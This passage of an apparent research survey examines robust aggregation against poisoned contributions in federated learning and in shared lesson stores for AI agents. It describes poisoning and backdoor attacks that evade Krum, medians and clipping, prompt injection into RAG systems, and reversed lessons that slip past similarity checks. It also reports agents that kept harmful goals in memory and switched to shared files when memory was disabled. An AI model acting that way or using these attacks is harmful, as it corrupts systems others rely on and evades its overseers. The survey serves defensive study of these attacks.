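With few attackers, the coefficient of the trimmed mean is close to zero, while those of the other rules stay near a constant. Krum, for example, returns a single client's update, which differs from the mean even if every client is honest. To fix this, Allouah and colleagues proposed *nearest neighbor mixing*. Before applying one of these rules, the server replaces each contribution with the average of the $n-f$ contributions closest to it, itself included. In the original example, this turns all four honest values into 1.0. They proved that mixing reduces the coefficients of Krum and both medians to the order of $f/n$, which is the best possible.

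The same coefficient determines how well training can go. After $T$ rounds with an $(f,\kappa)$-robust rule, Allouah and colleagues' algorithm finds a model for which the squared length of the honest clients' average gradient is at most

$$4\kappa G^2 + \frac{C}{T},$$

where $G^2$ is a limit on the variance of the honest clients' gradients and $C$ depends on the problem and the starting point. More training shrinks the second term but not the first. Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L_0, L_1)-Smoothness*, found a similar floor under weaker conditions on the loss function. In both results the floor vanishes if all honest clients have the same gradient.

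### Five premises

The guarantees depend on the following assumptions. If any of them is false, an attack won't necessarily succeed, but the theorems no longer limit the damage.

1. Corrupted contributors are a bounded minority. Every rule above needs this, with limits ranging from just under a half for the median to just under a quarter for Bulyan. The trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan also need a value for $f$ before they can run. The limit applies to each round separately, so a small share of attackers among all clients is not enough if many of them happen to take part in the same round.

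2. Identities are real, and each counts once. All the conditions compare $f$ with $n$, and none of the rules can check either number. If the client that sent 100 registers four more accounts and sends 100 from each, it outnumbers the four honest clients and the median becomes 100. Gillespie makes the premise explicit. His system leaves the checking of identities to a public-key infrastructure, in which each participant has a recognised signing key, and it admits one contribution per identity in each round.

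3. Honest contributions cluster. Blanchard and colleagues, like Yin and colleagues, assume that honest clients draw their data from the same distribution. Allouah and colleagues allow different data, but the error floor $4\kappa G^2$ rises with the differences. Tripathi and colleagues divided the CIFAR-10 photographs very unevenly among clients, and Krum's average accuracy across their attacks was only 26 to 28%, worse than that of the coordinate-wise median. Krum rejected the honest clients with Southwest planes for the same reason.

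4. Distance between contributions tracks difference in effect. Krum, Bulyan and the geometric median use distances to compute their results. The coordinate-wise rules don't, but $(f,\kappa)$-robustness measures their error as a distance too. In training, the theorems connect distance to effect by assuming a smooth loss function, one whose gradient changes only a little when the parameters do. Without such an assumption a small error can matter a great deal. Dhasade and colleagues give an example in which clients vote on a label by sending probabilities. If the honest average is (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) and the robust result is (0.49, 0.50, 0.01), the distance is only 0.014, but the system now chooses the second label instead of the first. For lessons, the server would first need a way to turn text into numbers whose distances reflect what the lessons make agents do.

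5. The aggregator computes on contributions and cannot be instructed by them. This applies to all the theorems, although none of them lists it among its assumptions. They define the rule as a fixed function that takes $n$ vectors and returns one, and Blanchard and colleagues add that the server itself is reliable. A malicious vector can change the result of the calculation but not which calculation the server performs. Gillespie relies on this when he has several machines compute the result independently: given the same contributions, each must arrive at the same output. A language model that merges lessons, as in FederatedSkill and FedSkillGit, does not meet this premise.

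## How attackers circumvented the rules, and how much that matters in practice

The guarantees for robust aggregation limit the error in each round to a multiple of the spread among honest updates. Malicious updates can therefore do harm without deviating more than honest ones. In a large model, they can still be far from the honest average, because tiny differences in many parameters add up to a large distance.

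Suppose a model has a million parameters, and honest updates vary around their mean with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each. A typical honest update then lies at a distance of

$$\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.01^2} = 10$$

from the mean. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018), pointed out that an attacker can spend this whole distance on one parameter. An update that equals the honest mean everywhere else can change that parameter by 10, or a thousand standard deviations, and still be no farther from the mean than an honest update. They designed Bulyan, which also trims each parameter separately, to close this gap in Krum.

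An attacker can also spread the distance evenly across all parameters. An update shifted by 0.01 in every parameter again lies exactly 10 from the mean, but no single parameter stands out, so trimming doesn't reliably remove it.

Krum may even select the shifted update over an honest one. Suppose 10 of 50 clients are malicious, and all 10 send the honest mean plus 0.01 in every parameter. If the honest deviations are independent, an honest update is at a squared distance of about 200 from every other update, honest or malicious. Krum scores each update by summing the squared distances to its 50 − 10 − 2 = 38 nearest neighbours, and returns the update with the lowest score. An honest update scores about 38 × 200 = 7,600. A malicious update scores only about 29 × 200 = 5,800, because nine of its neighbours are identical to it and add nothing to the sum, so Krum returns a malicious update.

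The error in that round is no larger than usual, since any honest update would also have been 10 away from the mean. The harm builds up over many rounds. Honest deviations point in random directions and mostly cancel out, so after 100 rounds they have moved a typical parameter by about $\sqrt{100} \times 0.01 = 0.1$. An attacker who pushes in the same direction every round moves the parameter by $100 \times 0.01 = 1$. The real drift will be smaller, because honest clients' updates counteract it as the model gets worse.

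A better rule can reduce this problem but not remove it. With 10 attackers among 50 clients, no rule can have a $\kappa$ below 10/30. The variance among honest clients is 100, so even the best possible guarantee allows an error of $\sqrt{100/3} \approx 5.8$ per round, more than half a standard deviation in every parameter. Recruiting more clients doesn't lower this figure if the attackers' share stays the same.

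### Attacks that stay within the spread

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) turned the small shift into a practical attack. The malicious clients train normally and use their own results to estimate the mean and standard deviation of each parameter, so the attacker doesn't need to see any honest client's update. Then the malicious clients all send the mean plus $z$ standard deviations.

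To control the median, the attackers need a few honest values to lie even farther out than theirs. With 24 malicious clients out of 50, two such values make a majority of 26. Baruch and colleagues calculate that $z$ can then be as high as 1.75. This looks optimistic, since on average only about one of the 26 honest values would lie beyond that point, but their experiments used 1.5 or less.

The experiments used a small network with about a million parameters, trained on CIFAR-10 with the data divided randomly among 51 clients. Without an attack, it reached 59.6% accuracy. In one experiment, 20% of the clients shifted every parameter by one standard deviation to make the model worse. In another, 24% planted a backdoor while keeping their shifts within 0.2 standard deviations. The backdoor made the model assign any image with a bright square in one corner to a chosen class.

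| Rule | Fall in accuracy under the general attack | Backdoor success | Accuracy on ordinary images with the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 28% | 7.3% | 59.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 80.7% | 55.6% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 84.3% | 51.9% |
| Krum | 66% | 95.1% | 52.5% |

The drops in the second column must be relative to the original accuracy, because subtracting Krum's drop as percentage points would give a negative accuracy. On that reading, the model trained with Krum ended at about 20% accuracy.

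The plain mean did best in both experiments. If 20% of the clients shift a parameter by one standard deviation, the mean moves by only 0.2 standard deviations, whereas Krum passes on the whole shift whenever it selects a malicious update. But the mean is still unsafe, because one client can replace the model by scaling up its update. Baruch and colleagues suggest that an attacker who doesn't know which aggregation rule is in use could have one client carry out that older attack and the rest carry out the new one.

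Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, designed a separate attack for each rule. They worked out the direction each parameter would move without an attack, then looked for malicious updates that would push the aggregate as far as possible the other way. Against Krum, one malicious client sends an update in the reverse direction, and the others send near-copies to make Krum more likely to select it. The attacker starts with a large step and halves it until Krum selects the update. Against the median and the trimmed mean, the malicious clients send values just beyond the largest or smallest honest value.

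The tests had 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. These are the error rates for a neural network that classified handwritten digits:

| Rule | No attack | Reversed labels | Attacker knows only its own clients | Attacker knows all clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 11% | 10% | 75% | 77% |
| Trimmed mean | 6% | 7% | 14% | 23% |
| Median | 6% | 16% | 28% | 32% |

Yin and colleagues had run their tests with malicious clients whose training labels were reversed. This kind of attack did little harm to Krum or the trimmed mean, but the optimised attack did much more harm to all three rules. It also worked on logistic regression, a simple classifier for which the rules come with guarantees on the error. When the attacker knew everything, the error rose from 14% to 80% with Krum and from 12% to 52% with the trimmed mean.

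Fang and colleagues stress that these results do not contradict the theorems. The theorems bound the error only up to a constant factor, so an error of $1/\sqrt{s}$ and one a hundred times as large satisfy the same guarantee. Fang and colleagues' data also did not fit Yin and colleagues' assumption of a common distribution, because half of the images of each digit went to one group of clients.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's *Manipulating the Byzantine* (2021) also presents attacks that need no knowledge of the aggregation rule. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (Shome and Eiers, 2026) describes two of them, Min-Max and Min-Sum. Both push the malicious update as far as they can in a harmful direction while limiting its distance from the honest updates. Min-Max limits the largest of these distances, and Min-Sum limits their sum. In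 the example with a million parameters, honest updates are about 14.1 apart. A malicious update that stays within 14.1 of all of them can shift every parameter by one standard deviation, the same shift as before.

### When honest clients differ

Honest updates differ both because each client trains on a random sample of examples and because clients have different kinds of data. The more they differ, the further attackers can move their own updates without standing out. Even when nobody attacks, a robust rule may discard honest clients because their data are unusual.

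*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) compared the rules on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients and unevenly divided data. The mean and the trimmed mean reached 86.6% accuracy, the median 84.2%, Bulyan 81.1% and Krum 46.9%. These figures are apparently for training without attackers, since the paper also gives 86.6% as the mean's accuracy before any attack.

The same difficulty arises outside model training. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) considers organisations that jointly check whether a language model treats two groups equally. For example, they might check whether a model that flags toxic comments flags comments about Christians and comments about Muslims equally often. The measure is the difference between the two rates, which can range from −1 to 1. Each auditor runs its own queries and reports only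 the counts. Among 20 honest auditors, the middle 90% of individual estimates spanned 0.14 when their queries were similar and 1.81, almost the whole range, when their queries were very different.

Robust rules can fail even when all the auditors are honest, as a made-up example shows. One auditor has 90 comments about group A and 10 about group B, and the model flags 80% of each. A second auditor has 10 about A and 90 about B, and the model flags 20% of each. Both auditors find no difference between the groups, so the mean, the median and any other rule whose output lies between its lowest and highest inputs will return zero. But over all 200 comments, the model flagged 74% of those about A and 26% of those about B, a difference of 48 percentage points.

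Biswas and colleagues therefore add up the auditors' counts before calculating the difference. This gives the right answer if everyone is honest, but it lets an adversary report very large invented counts. In one test with 20 honest auditors, two adversaries were enough to make a model with a true difference of −0.23 pass as fair. As a defense, each honest auditor checks whether the others' reports are consistent over time and gives less weight to anyone whose reports are not. When 23% of the auditors were adversaries, this kept the error between 0.02 and 0.05, compared with up to 0.26 under standard robust rules. The method requires a fixed group of auditors who all know who the others are.

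Some honest contributors to a lesson store are unusual too. If only one of the company's teams uses a certain kind of database, that team's advice on migrations may look as odd as an attacker's.

### Reducing the spread

Karimireddy and colleagues proposed two repairs that make honest updates more alike before the server applies a robust rule. The first is *momentum*. Each client sends a running average of its gradients instead of the latest one $g_t$:

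$$m_t = \beta\, m_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\, g_t .$$

With $\beta = 0.9$, the random part of an honest contribution shrinks to about 23% of its former size. In the example, the standard deviation falls from 0.01 to about 0.0023, so a shift of 0.01 is now more than four standard deviations and much easier to detect. But momentum only averages out variation from round to round, so if a client's data differ permanently from everyone else's, its running average differs too.

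The second repair, *bucketing*, deals with permanent differences between clients. The server puts the clients into small random groups, averages the updates within each group, and applies the robust rule to these averages. Groups of two halve the variance, but one malicious client spoils its whole group. Ten attackers among 100 clients can therefore spoil 10 of the 50 groups, which doubles the share of bad inputs from 10% to 20%. Bucketing therefore needs a rule that can tolerate a larger share of bad inputs than the share of attackers among the clients.

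Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2024) proved in *Understanding Byzantine Robustness in Federated Learning with A Black-box Server* that, when training uses momentum, the error from random sampling disappears over time. Only the error floor caused by differences between clients remains, as in Allouah and colleagues' theorem.

They also propose choosing the aggregation rule at random in each round and keeping it secret. An attacker who knows the rule can pick the attack that does the most damage against it, but one who doesn't can only expect the average damage over the possible rules. This should help against adaptive attacks like those of Fang and colleagues, which are designed with knowledge of the defense. It probably helps less against Baruch and colleagues' attack, which sends the same updates whatever the rule.

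### How many attackers are realistic

Shejwalkar and colleagues, a team of four that included two Google employees, argue that most of this research assumes far too many attackers. Google's keyboard app Gboard, which uses federated learning to predict the next word, has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of the clients would need to control 250 million phones. The team considers much smaller shares realistic and finds that attackers with those shares pose little danger.

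Shejwalkar and colleagues tested untargeted attacks on three datasets. When attackers could only change the training data on 0.1% of the clients, accuracy with the plain mean fell by between 0.1 and 2 percentage points. When they could send any update from 0.01% of the clients, it fell by 3.7 points on CIFAR-10, 9 on a dataset of purchases and 10 on handwritten characters. The researchers call the plain mean "highly robust" on this evidence, which is generous given that attackers controlling one client in 10,000 lowered accuracy by as much as 10 points.

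Their case for simple defenses is stronger. With robust rules, attacks from 1% of the clients lowered accuracy by less than one point in most settings, and norm clipping protected the model as well as more elaborate methods. For federations of up to about a hundred organisations, such as banks or hospitals, they found that poisoned training data had no effect even when the server took a plain mean of the updates. They considered malicious updates unlikely there because the members have contracts with each other and professionals maintain their software.

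The share of malicious clients matters so much partly because of chance. Suppose a server picks ten clients at random for each round. If 20% of all clients are malicious, at least half of those picked will be malicious in about one round in 30, and no rule can guarantee anything in those rounds. If 1% are malicious, this happens about once in 40 million rounds.

These results do not cover backdoors, though. A company that follows the advice to rely on simple defenses is still exposed to attacks like the one by Wang and colleagues, which evaded clipping and needed no more than 1% of the clients.

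Later attacks try to answer the objection that poisoning is impractical. Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, accept that most attacks are impractical because they need constant communication among the malicious clients. If an attack needs 20% of a million clients, the attacker has to coordinate 200,000 devices, and firewalls may detect the traffic. In their attack, the devices don't communicate with each other. Malware on each device shifts the local update in a direction fixed in advance, and calculates the size of the shift from the shared models the server has sent so far. Mouri and colleagues report that this got past eight defenses on six datasets.

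This removes the effort of coordination, but someone still has to infect the devices. Mouri and colleagues point to existing malware that spread widely, and describe a hypothetical attack on Gboard. Other researchers have suggested creating fake clients instead of infecting real ones, which is easy if the server accepts anyone who registers but difficult if it verifies its clients.

*EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence that does not assume a fixed share of attackers. Malicious clients decide in each round whether to attack or to behave well and gain trust, so some rounds contain no poisoned updates and others may contain many. The server groups similar updates and uses at least two clients it knows to be honest to recognise the good group. Zhang and colleagues report that the method works even with a high share of attackers, which is plausible because it no longer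 relies on the majority to define what is normal. But the operator has to find a few clients it can trust without question.

Tests still commonly use large shares of attackers. Shome and Eiers, for example, tested their own defense with 9 malicious clients out of 25 (36%), and all clients drew data from the same distribution. Their defense was the most accurate in 7 of 18 combinations of attack and dataset, and within 1.7 points of the best in the others. The large share of attackers makes this a hard test, but it is easy in another way because the honest clients are so alike. For now, both sides of the dispute rely mainly on estimates of what an attack would cost.

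The reassuring results apply only partly to lesson stores. A store that keeps its entries separate does not dilute a rare attacker's lesson, so the lesson stays as harmful as when it arrived until someone removes or corrects it.

A lesson store may also have far fewer contributors. FedSkillGit has ten clients, three of which contribute in each round, so one malicious client would be 10% of the membership and a third of the contributors in any round it joined. Three contributions are too few for Krum or Bulyan to guarantee protection against a single attacker, even if the lessons were lists of numbers.

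## Why distance does not measure agreement between written lessons

To apply robust aggregation to lessons, a curator first has to turn each one into a list of numbers. The usual tool is an *embedding* model, a neural network that maps a text to a vector of several hundred or several thousand numbers. Developers train these models to place related texts close together, and a store that retrieves lessons by resemblance often has one already. The standard measure of closeness is cosine similarity,

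$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

which is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

Krum and the medians can be applied to embeddings as easily as to model updates, but their guarantees are useful only if lessons with similar embeddings have similar effects on the agents that follow them.

### Three lessons about migrations

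Suppose three agents contribute these lessons:

- A: "Run migrations before deploying."
- B: "Run migrations after deploying."
- C: "Change the database first, then release the new code."

An agent does the same thing whether it follows A or C, and does the opposite if it follows B. Yet A and B differ by one word in four, while A and C share no words.

Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared a similar trio on nine embedding models. The sentences were "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity", a paraphrase of it and a negation of it. The paraphrase had a cosine similarity of 0.82 to 0.95 with the original, and the negation 0.93 to 0.97. Eight models placed the negation closer, and the ninth gave both the same value.

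This example is worse than average. On a larger set of sentence pairs that people had rated as nearly equivalent, the models placed the paraphrase closer to the original sentence than the negation in 77% of cases. With looser paraphrases, the figure fell to 48%. Lessons that agents write independently about the same experience will probably often differ as much as those looser paraphrases.

Other tests also show that embedding models make such mistakes, but the results differ on which changes are hardest to detect. In *Sentence Smith* (2025), the models were wrong 29% of the time on negated sentences and 21% of the time on sentences with two roles swapped. *ALEE* (2026), which covers many languages, found explicit negation the easiest change to detect, while antonyms and role swaps were harder. Replacing "before" with "after" is a change of this harder kind.

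This is hardly a defect for retrieval. An agent that is about to run a migration needs lessons on that topic, whichever order they recommend. Cao warns that retraining an embedding model to reflect negation may make it worse at retrieval, and proposes giving more weight to the dimensions that reflect negation only in tasks where negation matters.

### Checks that approve reversals

Some agent systems already use embeddings to decide whether two texts agree. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a production check meant to catch rewrites that change the meaning of an instruction. The check raises an alarm if the cosine similarity between the old and new versions falls below 0.60. It raised no alarm for any of the 56 meaning-changing rewrites Frias tested, including one that replaced "withhold the study drug" with "administer the study drug", at a similarity of 0.96.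 Even the best threshold, chosen using the test data, was right only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The check did worst on changes from "must" to "should" and on altered quantities.

A curator that rewords lessons when it merges them would need such a check. Many stores would also want to remove duplicates, because that limits attackers who submit hundreds of copies. Frias tested a widely used filter that treats texts as duplicates when their similarity is above 0.95. In 20 to 90% of cases, the filter dropped a text that disagreed with the one it kept. A store with such a filter could delete a correction and keep the mistake it was meant to fix.

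Embeddings do contain some information about whether two lessons agree. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that kept the same amount of the original wording, the two best models gave a random paraphrase a higher similarity than a random reversal 79 to 90% of the time. But in ordinary writing, people reverse an instruction by changing a word or two and restate it by changing nearly every word, so the difference in wording affects similarity more than the difference in meaning does.

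An obvious fix is to account for the shared wording. A formula that did this was 75% accurate on one set of test texts but only 53% on another set from a separate writing session. A model trained to recognise contradictions lost its advantage in much the same way. The audit used only ten text pairs per condition and one annotator. Better embedding models may also narrow the gap. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) describes training them on examples of negation and hedging generated by a language model.

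### What the rules would return

A coordinate-wise median can be used on model updates because any list of parameters gives a model that runs. But the coordinate-wise median of several embeddings may not be the embedding of any sentence. In the earlier example with three updates, the median was (0, 0, 0). An embedding with these values has no direction, so its cosine similarity to any lesson is undefined. The median also depends on the choice of axes, so rotating all the embeddings together can change which point is the median, even though every similarity between them stays the same.

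The trimmed mean and the geometric median also usually return a point between lessons. The curator could try to translate this point back into words. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) reports attempts to do this with the embeddings of real sentences, which should be easier. A question about the early warning signs of type 2 diabetes in adults came back as a question about its symptoms and treatment. A sentence about a novel's publication in London in 1847 came back without London. A lesson on migrations could lose the word "before" just as easily.

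Norm clipping does nothing here, because cosine similarity ignores a vector's length.

Krum avoids the problem of translation because it returns one of the contributed lessons. It can return the wrong one, though. Suppose four honest agents recommend running migrations first, each in their own words, with a similarity of 0.85 between any two. An attacker copies the first agent's lesson and changes "before" to "after". The copy has a similarity of 0.96 to the original and 0.85 to the other three. For vectors of length one, the squared distance is $2(1-\cos)$, so these similarities become squared distances of 0.30 and 0.08. With five lessons and one attacker, Krum adds up the squared distances to each lesson's two nearest neighbours:

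| Lesson | Two nearest neighbours | Score |
|---|---|---|
| First honest lesson | Reversed copy, any other lesson | 0.08 + 0.30 = 0.38 |
| Reversed copy | First honest lesson, any other lesson | 0.08 + 0.30 = 0.38 |
| Each of the other honest lessons | Any two lessons | 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.60 |

The reversed copy ties for first place, and a slight rewording that moves it towards one of the other lessons would let it win outright. This does not violate Krum's theorem, whose only measure of a lesson is its squared distance from the average of the honest lessons. That distance is about 0.13 for the reversed copy and about 0.11 for an honest lesson, so by this measure the opposite advice is almost as good as the honest advice.

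### The honest outlier

Choosing the most typical lesson can also go wrong without an attacker. Suppose nine of the company's agents have added fields to tables and learned to run the migration first, since the new code needs the new field. A tenth agent had to remove a field. It also ran the migration first, which crashed the old code that was still using the field. This agent writes, "When removing a field, deploy the new code first, then run the migration."

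The tenth lesson is correct, and it is the only one that would prevent the next crash. But it is far from the other nine, and its wording resembles the attacker's reversed copy, so a filter strict enough to exclude the copy would probably exclude the tenth lesson too.

In federated learning, Krum also rejects honest clients with unusual data, and the main harm is lower accuracy on unusual inputs. Rejecting unusual lessons from a lesson store may be more serious, because a capable agent often knows the common advice already and uses the store for what it would not have guessed.

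*When Latent Agents Lie* (Brito and Baquero, 2026) makes the same point about agents that work in teams. An honest agent can be an outlier because it saw something the others did not. The paper used 65 puzzles in which each agent knows some facts that the rest of the team lacks. When the agents exchanged text messages, the team solved 16 puzzles in one run, and 7 of those answers became wrong when a particular agent was removed. When the agents passed on their internal state instead of text, the same was true of 10 out of 21 correct answers. A majority vote among agents working alone solved 12 puzzles, compared with 15 for the team exchanging text in the main run.

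They also tried a filter, in which a verifier scored each agent's message and could exclude its contribution. With one agent per puzzle lying, the verifier excluded 33 of the 65 liars (51%) and 89 of the 188 honest agents (47%), so it barely distinguished between them. The model was small and solved few of the puzzles, so a stronger verifier might do better, but it would still have to judge a claim about facts it had never seen.

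### A curator that reads what it merges

A curator is more likely to give the lessons to a language model and ask for a merged version. A good model can detect that "before" and "after" conflict, and perhaps that the tenth agent's warning applies only to removals. But the model has to read the lessons to do this, so the text of one lesson can influence how it treats the others.

The closest evidence comes from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers a question using documents retrieved from a collection. Like a curator, the model reads several texts and writes one. In *RAGSentinel*, Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026) placed one malicious document among ten and counted how often the model gave the attacker's wrong answer. Without a defense, prompt injection succeeded for 24 to 53% of questions, depending on the model and question set. In a plain mean, one contribution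 out of ten would have a weight of 10%.

Documents written to support a false answer, without any instructions to the model, succeeded for 32 to 61% of questions. InstructRAG, a defense that relies on the model's own judgment to set aside bad documents, helped little. Prompt injection still succeeded against it for 18 to 52% of questions. The models had 7 to 8 billion parameters and the attacker knew the question in advance, so the rates may be lower for a large model merging lessons.

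One attack on RAG systems uses a single document to make the model treat the correct answer as outdated. A curator would be an attractive target because it is supposed to replace outdated advice. If an attacker submitted a false lesson as a replacement for the old rule on migrations, the curator could delete the sound rule as well as add the false one.

### Two proofs that use embeddings

Two recent defenses for RAG apply ideas from robust aggregation to embeddings and come with proofs.

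*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) retrieves eight documents and forms all 56 possible groups of three. It joins the embeddings in each group into one long vector, then selects the group whose vector has the smallest ball around it containing more than half of all the group vectors. The language model receives a weighted average of the three embeddings in that group. Open models can take this average directly as input, so it doesn't have to be translated back into words. In a lesson store, this average would be an entry that no person could read or check.

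The method needs more than half of the groups to be free of poison. With $K$ documents, $\varepsilon$ of them poisoned, and groups of size $n$, this means

$$\binom{K-\varepsilon}{n} > \frac{1}{2}\binom{K}{n}.$$

With one poisoned document among eight, 35 of the 56 groups are clean. With two, only 20 are, so the proof covers only one poisoned document. The experiments also poisoned one document in eight, and attacks succeeded at most 9% of the time across six models and four kinds of attack. Tan and colleagues also tested two of these models without a defense, and one of the attacks succeeded on 18 to 48% of questions.

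The certificate is much weaker than these results. It limits the angle by which poisoning can move the selected vector. Under attack, that limit averaged between 0.84 and 2.34 radians, or 48 to 134 degrees. The embeddings of the instructions to withhold and to administer the study drug were about 16 degrees apart. The comparison is rough because the embedding models differ, but poisoning could evidently turn a lesson into its opposite without exceeding the certified limit.

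To show that the selected group is clean, Tan and colleagues must also assume that most clean groups lie close together and that every group with a poisoned document lies clearly outside that cluster. They state this assumption in an appendix and acknowledge that no geometric method can guarantee a clean choice without it.

The RAGSentinel defense measures something closer to a document's effect. It runs a separate model on the question alone and then on the question with each document, and records how each document changes the model's internal state. It subtracts the average change from each of these changes, computes the geometric median of the results, and rejects documents that are far from the median and from their nearest neighbours. At most half of the documents reach the model that answers the question.

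The proof assumes that fewer than half of the documents are poisoned, that the clean ones produce similar changes, and that each poisoned one produces a clearly different change. If the difference is large enough, every document that passes the filter is clean. When one document in ten was malicious, attacks succeeded at most 11% of the time, and prompt injection at most 10%. The separate model only supplies numbers for a fixed calculation, so the filter cannot follow an instruction in a document about what to keep.

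When four of the ten documents were poisoned, the attack succeeded more often than the system answered correctly, even though most documents were honest. The theorem helps explain this because one of its conditions contains the factor $k/(k-2k')$, where $k'$ of the $k$ documents are poisoned. The factor rises from 1.25 with one poisoned document to 5 with four, so the honest documents have to agree four times as closely.

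Some lessons may meet these assumptions. If ten agents report which command runs a project's tests, honest reports should agree because there is one right answer. The lessons on migrations don't meet the assumptions, because the right order depends on whether the migration adds or removes a field. A filter that keeps five lessons out of ten would probably discard the tenth agent's warning, and a copy that reverses a lesson's advice may not stand out from the original.

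### Robust rules for scores

Another approach leaves the lessons as text and applies robust rules only to their scores. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) studied panels of language models that rate a text on four or five qualities, such as correctness and clarity. Panels usually report the mean rating, but RoPoLL uses the geometric median. Suppose three judges rate a lesson on three qualities, and their ratings are recorded as (4, 4, 4), (3, 3, 4) and (0, 0, 0), with zeros for the third judge because its output was unreadable. The mean is about (2.3, 2.3, 2.7), but the geometric median is (3, 3, 4), the second judge's rating.

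Failures like the third judge's are common enough to matter. The smallest of the 13 judges gave unreadable output for a third of the prompts in one multilingual test. When Acharya and colleagues corrupted 30% of the ratings, a panel of three judges totalling 38 billion parameters was more accurate than a single judge with 675 billion. The largest gains, up to a thousandfold, came when the corrupted ratings were far outside the permitted scale, where a range check would have caught them. The mean was still better when judges made only small, unbiased errors.

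On a fixed scale, the distance between ratings has a clear meaning, and honest judges have a reason to agree. This theorem treats faulty judges as the attackers, but a lesson store must also handle malicious lessons. Every judge reads the same lesson, so a lesson that misleads a language model could raise most of the ratings at once, and the median with them. The judges' failures were correlated, at 0.45 to 0.53.

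*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-Anchored Consensus, a method in which the agents themselves do the scoring. Each agent answers a question, sends its answer to its neighbours, and rates the answers it receives. It discards up to $F$ of the lowest-rated answers, provided it rates them below its own, and revises its answer using the rest. An agent therefore never keeps an answer that it rates below every answer from a reliable agent. A condition on the network ensures that agents still receive information after discarding $F$ answers.

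Self-Anchored Consensus was compared with an earlier method that relies on the confidence each agent reports for itself. In a test on competition mathematics, four copies of GPT-5.6 Sol worked with three malicious agents that always claimed full confidence. The honest agents' accuracy fell from 100% to 10% under the earlier method, but only to 93% under Self-Anchored Consensus. FederatedSkill has a weakness similar to the earlier method's, since it relies on the scores that clients report for their own patches.

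Mathematics suits this method because a capable model can check an answer by working through the problem. A lesson is harder to rate without a task to try it on, and agents that have never removed a field might well give the tenth agent's warning a low rating. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an overconfident agent can reject correct answers and remain wrong. The method also requires many calls to a language model, with seven agents and six rounds taking 91 calls for one question.

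### Numbers that a lesson store could aggregate

The classical rules fit best where a store already averages measurements. FedSkillGit, for example, publishes a new skill document only if the clients' average score does not fall. Suppose the old average was 0.70 and nine honest clients give a slightly worse new document 0.68. If a malicious tenth client reports 1.00, the average is 0.712 and the server publishes the document. A server that used the median, 0.68, would reject it. The guarantee then covers scores between 0 and 1, and no client can influence the rule through the text of a lesson.

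The median can also hide serious harm to a minority. If a new rule helps nine teams slightly and makes every migration fail for the tenth, the median score improves. A store can reduce this risk by keeping separate scores for different kinds of task, but each score then uses fewer reports, so a few malicious clients can more easily form a majority.

A curator could also take the median of numerical settings inside lessons. If five agents recommend updating 500, 1,000, 1,000, 2,000 and 10 million rows at a time, the median of 1,000 is a sensible choice. But the curator must first interpret the text to establish that all five lessons concern the same operation on similar tables. Embeddings can help it find lessons on the same subject, but it needs some other way to tell whether they agree.

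## Malicious contributors and honest agents that pass on poisoned inputs

Robust aggregation starts from the assumption that corrupted contributors are a minority. In federated learning, researchers usually estimate their number by asking how many devices an attacker could control. For a lesson store, this estimate can be far too low, because agents also learn from web pages, documents and emails. An attacker who controls none of the company's agents can still put a false statement where many of them will read it.

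A bad lesson can come from four kinds of contributor:

| Contributor | What it can do | Does banning it help? |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious: the operator wants to do harm | Choose any content, repeat it, and adapt it to the store's defenses | Yes, until the operator registers under another name |
| Compromised: an attacker has taken over an honest operator's agent | The same, with the honest operator's access and reputation | Yes, but the ban can end once the operator has regained control |
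| Relaying: an honest agent repeats poison from something it read | Pass on what the source contains, as the agent understood it | No, because other agents will read the same source |
| Mistaken: an honest agent draws a wrong conclusion | Contribute errors that nobody planned | Rarely, and the store loses the agent's good lessons too |

Banning a contributor doesn't remove what it has already stored. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments with agents whose system prompts contained harmful goals. These agents could store the goals for a later agent to pursue, even one running a different model. When the experimenters switched off the memory function, some agents used shared files instead.

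The line between compromised and relaying agents is blurry. A web page may contain an instruction to remember something, and an agent may obey it but otherwise carry on with its task. Treating this agent as relaying is more useful, because the attacker has no lasting control over it. If the lesson is rejected, the attacker must change the page and wait for agents to read it again, whereas an attacker who had taken over the agent could respond by submitting a better lesson.

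All four kinds count as Byzantine, since that term covers both faults and malice. The theorems on robust aggregation therefore also apply to poison that honest agents pass on, as long as it is counted among the corrupted contributions.

### One poisoned page and 600 readers

Suppose a database service doesn't make its own backup before every migration, and 1,000 agents report whether it does. If 1% of the agents are malicious, the curator receives 10 false reports and 990 true ones, and a majority rule gives the right answer. Now suppose that no agent is malicious, but 600 have read a page on which an attacker wrote that the service does make these backups. If they all believe it, the curator receives 600 false reports and 400 true ones. The majority rule then gives the wrong answer, and agents across the company stop making backups.

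Some of the 600 agents that read the page may not believe it. If the other 400 all report the truth, the falsehood needs 501 votes for a majority, or about 84% of the readers. But agents that never looked into the question probably have nothing to report. If only the readers send a lesson, 301 believers are enough. Agents running the same model also tend to make the same errors, so nearly all of the readers may believe the page, or hardly any.

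In general, let $f_a$ be the number of malicious and compromised agents, $P$ the set of poisoned sources, and $r_s$ the number of agents that relied on source $s$. The number of false reports due to attackers can be as high as

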